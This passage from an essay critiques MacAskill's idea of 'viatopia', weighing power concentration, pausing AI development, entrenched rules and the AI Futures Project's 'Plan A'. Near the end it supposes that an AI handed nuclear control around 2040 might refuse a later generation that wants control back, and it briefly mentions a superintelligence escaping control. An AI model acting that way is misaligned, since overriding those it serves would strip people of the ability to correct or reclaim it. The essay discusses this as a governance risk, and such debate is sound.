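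MacAskill argues for spreading power in reply to others who fear existential risk. Wiblin (2026) reports in *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* that many of them would accept a single strong power that could stop everyone else from building dangerous weapons. MacAskill answers that any one ruler probably has the wrong moral views, and that people with total power hear too little disagreement to improve their views. He adds that the rulers who have come closest to total power, such as Stalin, Hitler and Mao, were not a random sample of humanity.

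If governments are going to build superintelligence, he would therefore rather have a coalition of democracies do it than the United States alone. Any one country might become a dictatorship, but five are unlikely to do so together. If each had a 20% chance, independently of the others, the chance of losing all five would be

0.2⁵ ≈ 0.0003,

or about one in 3,000. But the chance of losing at least one would be 67%, so the coalition's safeguards would have to work with a dictator at the table. The chances may not be independent either, since propaganda methods that ruin one democracy could spread to the next. MacAskill admits there is "a huge tension" between wanting to spread power and designing such a project, and he is unsure whether it would be better than leaving the work to private companies under regulation.

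### Faster cures or more time

MacAskill tests protopianism by asking whether we should speed AI up to cure disease and create wealth, or slow it down and invest in wisdom, security and coordination. Viatopians must answer the same question.

Whether a utopian should hurry or wait depends on which utopia she wants. If she wants galaxies full of happy minds, Bostrom's arithmetic implies that even a tiny gain in safety is worth waiting for. If she wants a utopia that her elderly parents will live to see, she may want to hurry. Both answers are firm, but each relies on a picture of the future that most people do not share.

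A protopian would start with the sick, because she can see their suffering directly. She would speed up the development of AI systems that find drugs, and deal with fraud, lost jobs and dangerous models as each problem appeared. But Popper also wanted reversible steps. Nobody could reverse the release of a superintelligence that escaped control, so a careful protopian might slow down before that point.

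A viatopian would ask which choice leaves society better able to steer. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he opposes halting now but would slow down, and perhaps stop, once AI can do AI research at a human level, because that will probably be the fastest and most dangerous period. By then, AI could help with safety research, governments would be more alarmed, and researchers could study the systems that came just before the dangerous ones. He argues that banning new training runs today would let less scrupulous companies catch up. They could also keep stockpiling chips, so progress might be faster than ever if somebody broke the ban. He would like a panel of experts, including Hinton, Bengio and some sceptics, to say when the critical period has begun, and an international convention to decide what to do next.

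This is a reasonable plan, but a viatopian could reject it without rejecting anything in the essay. Ann might think that governments will never manage a halt at the critical moment unless they have practised with an earlier one, while Ben might agree with MacAskill about the chips. They want the same goods and conditions but disagree about how companies and governments behave. The list also doesn't weight its items, so if slowing down made war less likely but left poor countries poor for longer, Ann and Ben would have to decide for themselves which mattered more.

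Viatopia excludes some answers. It counts against a race that would give one company lasting control, even if cures came sooner, and against the permanent ban that Torres wants, which would close off most futures. This guidance is useful, but most of the options that governments consider lie between those two.

It also matters how a viatopian counts the people who die waiting. Suppose she goes by expected value alone. Replacing our present course (0.08) with viatopia (at least 0.5) adds at least 0.42. If the future lasts a billion years, a year's delay costs about a billionth of its value. She should accept the delay if it raises the chance of viatopia by Δ, where

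0.42 × Δ > 0.08 × 10⁻⁹,

which means a gain of about one in five billion. The 55 million people whom superintelligence might have saved that year make no visible difference to the sum. The harm objection therefore applies to a stopping place as much as to a paradise, if the people aiming for it calculate in this way. MacAskill's rejection of harmful means would restrain them, but it is a separate moral commitment that somebody could drop while keeping the definition.

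### Near-best by whose standards?

A critic could say that the "near-best" standard implicitly reintroduces maximising. Combined with the argument that the target is narrow, that standard implies that a free, happy and peaceful world may not be good enough.

The best reply is that "viatopia" doesn't specify which future is best. Someone who wants people to live peacefully on a restored Earth can regard that as near-best, and would then count a society that reliably protects it as a viatopia. Any demand for more comes from a person's own moral theory. MacAskill himself has been developing a theory that puts less weight on quantity, which he calls the saturation view. As Wiblin summarises it, further copies of the same kind of life add less and less value, so a varied future is better than endless repetition of one perfect life. A drawback is that further suffering of a familiar kind also counts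 for less and less.

But if each person applies their own standard, a society can be on track for one person and off track for another. Travellers from Edinburgh to Paris and to Amsterdam can share a train as far as London, but that train is no use to someone going to Oslo or to someone who would rather stay at home. More people can share a stopping place than a destination, so viatopia weakens the plurality objection but does not remove it.

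People who would rather humanity stayed on Earth may question the first two goods on the list. Gorichanaz (2024), in *Toward Humanity-Centered Design without Hubris*, objects that longtermists assume technological progress is good and stagnation bad. Amish communities restrict machines because they think some of them weaken families and neighbourhoods, and many monks take a vow of poverty. A defender of viatopia can answer that a society doesn't have to use its capabilities, and that a rich society can choose whether to live simply while a poor one has no choice. That is a good answer about tractors but a poor one about weapons, because an Amish farmer can't opt out of a world in which his neighbours know how to make a plague, and that knowledge can't be undone. Better technology can also help a tyrant stay in power. Because it closes off some futures as it opens others, it is much further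 from being something everyone wants than a low risk of catastrophe is.

The definition also doesn't specify whether a near-best future includes humans. Wiblin lists how to share power among humans, AIs and future generations as one of the questions that viatopia leaves unanswered. The condition about keeping options open does protect humanity, because a society that let humans die out could never undo it and so would have failed as a viatopia. But this protection lasts only while society remains a viatopia. A later generation could still choose a civilisation without humans, though viatopia would have given objectors more time to make their case.

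### Who says that society is on track

The well-informed observer in MacAskill's definition is hypothetical, so in practice an official, a panel or an AI would have to judge whether a society had reached viatopia. A government would have an obvious interest in claiming that its country had. An AI's judgment would depend heavily on the few employees who had shaped its character. MacAskill wants AIs to have only broad and uncontroversial social aims, but somebody has to decide which aims are uncontroversial.

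A reader who commented on the essay at Forethought complained about its constant use of "we". The reader wrote that most people are unwilling or unable to have the discussion MacAskill wants, and that hoping they will reach a useful consensus is itself a kind of utopianism.

MacAskill could reply that people can check simpler things without needing a consensus or certification: whether critics can publish, whether the losers of one election can win the next, whether any company or general could seize power, and whether the risk of catastrophe is falling. None of these checks requires an opinion about how best to use a galaxy's resources. This seems the most defensible form of viatopia, because it replaces a probability that nobody can estimate with tests that ordinary citizens can apply. It also makes viatopia look much more like a well-run liberal democracy than a new third way, though that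 may not be a drawback.

The knowledge objection is also much weaker here. MacAskill concedes it at the start, and a citizen doesn't need to know what an ideal society is to see that censorship or nuclear war would make mistakes harder to correct. She would need to know far more to say that her country had an expected value of 0.5.

### Rules that nobody can easily overturn

Critics of lock-in will be suspicious of the fifth steering condition, that nobody should be able to overturn the arrangements easily. MacAskill acknowledges the tension and distinguishes lock-in from "lock-out", his term for fixing in place a deliberately open-ended process. His model is the United States Constitution, which protects free speech and lets later generations change the law. The ban on settling other stars before 2100 would be another example of lock-out. Ships that left early might take the best places,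 and later ships could not overtake them, so a ban would keep the question open until people were ready to answer it.

There is a strong argument for some entrenchment. If a bare majority could quickly abolish elections, elections would not keep anyone's options open for long. Every open society makes a few rules hard to change so that it can keep changing everything else.

The American example also shows the danger of postponing decisions. No women or enslaved people took part in the convention that wrote the Constitution in 1787. The delegates could not agree about the slave trade, so they barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and barred any amendment to that clause until then. They postponed a hard decision to a fixed date, much as MacAskill proposes for the stars, and traders brought in tens of thousands more people before that date. Postponing a decision is fair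 only if the people harmed by the delay have a say in it. A ban on starships would pass this test far more easily, since going without a starship for 75 years is a small hardship.

The Constitution is also hard to amend. Thirteen of the fifty states can block any change, and the thirteen smallest have under 5% of the population. Yet Americans have amended it 27 times, and courts have reinterpreted it far more often. If a superintelligence enforced the rules exactly as written, that flexibility might disappear, and rules that "cannot be easily overturned" could become impossible to overturn. The obvious remedy is to give every entrenched rule an end date and let people, rather than machines, decide whether to renew it. But whoever enforced the rules might refuse to let them lapse, as Hanson feared would happen with the long reflection.

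Another reader at Forethought suggested viatopia "all the way down", a society that never gives a final answer about how to live and always stays able to improve. That would be the most consistent response to the fear of lock-in. It would also mean permanently giving up irreversible steps, which probably include settling a distant galaxy.

### Markets, persuasion and many cultures

One of the essay's readers argued that markets may be the best route to viatopia. Governments would prevent any one superintelligence from gaining a monopoly, tax activities that harm other people, and let a good future emerge without designing it. Another reader pointed out that, in economic theory, markets without monopolies or other failures are only guaranteed to reach a point where nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. That is already true if one man owns 99 loaves and a hungry family owns one, because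 the family can gain only if he gives something up. A government may therefore have to redistribute a great deal before markets can lead to a good outcome. The first reader agreed that redistribution was part of the plan. The proposal is attractive because countries already have competition law and taxes, but it works only if they can tax the owners of superintelligence, who might be more powerful than the tax authorities.

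A few months before MacAskill's essay, Arel (2025) asked in *Viatopia and Buy-In* how to win support for the idea, which MacAskill had already sketched. Arel considers AI companies, governments and the public in turn. He thinks most people want enough rather than as much as possible, so abundance would satisfy them while society continued to make moral progress. He proposes an "existential compromise" in which people who want a modest utopia could keep it for ever, and nobody could leave the solar system, or perhaps the galaxy, until humanity had made an informed decision about the rest. He acknowledges that people compete for status however rich they are, that some will be impatient, and that some will reject the idea of moral progress. He also notes that nobody can measure or reward moral progress without knowing which direction it lies in.

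Arel also says that advocates need not talk to the public about "weird sci-fi possibilities and the deep future". This is probably sound advice on persuasion, but it does little to answer the consent objection, because people who vote for better health care and cheap energy have not agreed to a process for deciding what to do with the galaxies.

In *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?*, Ramsahoye (2026) wants a "metautopia" of many self-governing cultures and examines a problem that Nozick's framework left open. The two factors that matter in his account are how well each culture can pass on its way of life and how easily people and ideas can cross its borders.

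| | Closed borders | Open borders |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong cultures** | Sealed communities that nobody can leave | Metautopia |
| **Weak cultures** | Permanent stagnation | One culture takes over everywhere |

The same defences serve good and bad purposes. A filter that protects a small community from foreign propaganda also stops its children from learning that they could live differently. Metautopia is possible only if the defences can be selective, and the paper leaves open whether they can. Ramsahoye thinks the world should intervene, without violence, where a regime traps its members. If cultures that try to convert everyone could not be contained, he thinks the others might have to exclude or "even" eliminate them, so the harm objection partly applies here too.

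Ramsahoye puts viatopia first in a sequence, followed by metautopia and perhaps eventually by "syntopia", in which humanity has converged on a universal morality while people still move between different ways of life. Berlin would have recognised this as the old ideal in which all good things fit together. Ramsahoye offers syntopia only as a distant possibility, but it shows how easily a plan to avoid a final state can end up including one.

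### Plan A

The most detailed route so far came in July 2026 from the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo. Their Plan A is a year-by-year story up to 2040 in which the United States makes only good decisions and other countries behave as they normally would. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of it, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the plan should serve as a floor, so that voters can ask any politician with a different policy whether it would lead to a better outcome.

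The story goes as follows:

1. The United States and China agree to regulate AI together. They take control of the supply of new chips, track down about 98.5% of existing ones, and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect.
2. In the early 2030s they let AI advance under a shared limit, which they raise at the same pace. Each citizen receives a share of the new wealth.
3. In the mid-2030s they pause at AIs about as capable as the greatest human experts. They keep these AIs in guarded data centres and set them to work on making later systems safe.
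4. Around 2040, once they are sure that the AIs share human goals, they give them the final say over such things as nuclear weapons. Human governments continue to make ordinary policy.
5. Superintelligence follows, soon afterwards or much later, depending on how long the AIs need to make it safe.

The planners do not want to go more slowly, because treaties tend to collapse within a few decades and someone might eventually use the hidden 1.5% of chips to build a dangerous AI. Their plan partly answers MacAskill's objection to an early halt, since the agreement covers chips and slower companies as well as training. The plan also matches his preference for pausing at human level. But he would put democracies in charge, whereas Plan A needs China from the start.

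Plan A mainly describes how to reach a good future, and says less about what that future should contain. It leaves the hardest questions about values to a later stage, when countries, companies and individuals would give AIs their own values and the AIs would bargain over the conflicts. But it does describe parts of the outcome. In Alexander's account, superintelligences consult human governments and then help to chart "the best possible future for humanity among the stars". The supplements even discuss what kind of auction should allocate galaxies. An auction suits people who want galaxies and can pay for them, but it offers much less to someone who thinks that nobody should own one.

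The handover around 2040 is also the kind of step that critics of lock-in fear. An AI that controls the nuclear weapons could refuse to launch them for a man attempting a coup, which almost everyone would welcome, but it could also refuse a later generation that wanted control back. The planners would say that an AI with the right goals would return control when people had good reason to ask. The safety of the handover would then depend on whether people in 2040 were right about the AI's goals.

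Two governments would make that judgement for the whole world, though about four in five people live in other countries. Those countries would receive data centres, access to the AIs and part of the wealth, but Alexander describes them as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". He also says the planners moved the material on space out of the main text because they feared it would put off policymakers in Washington. It is still in the epilogue, but a senator could win an election by supporting the agreement with China for the sake of safety and cancer cures, without telling voters about the plans for space.
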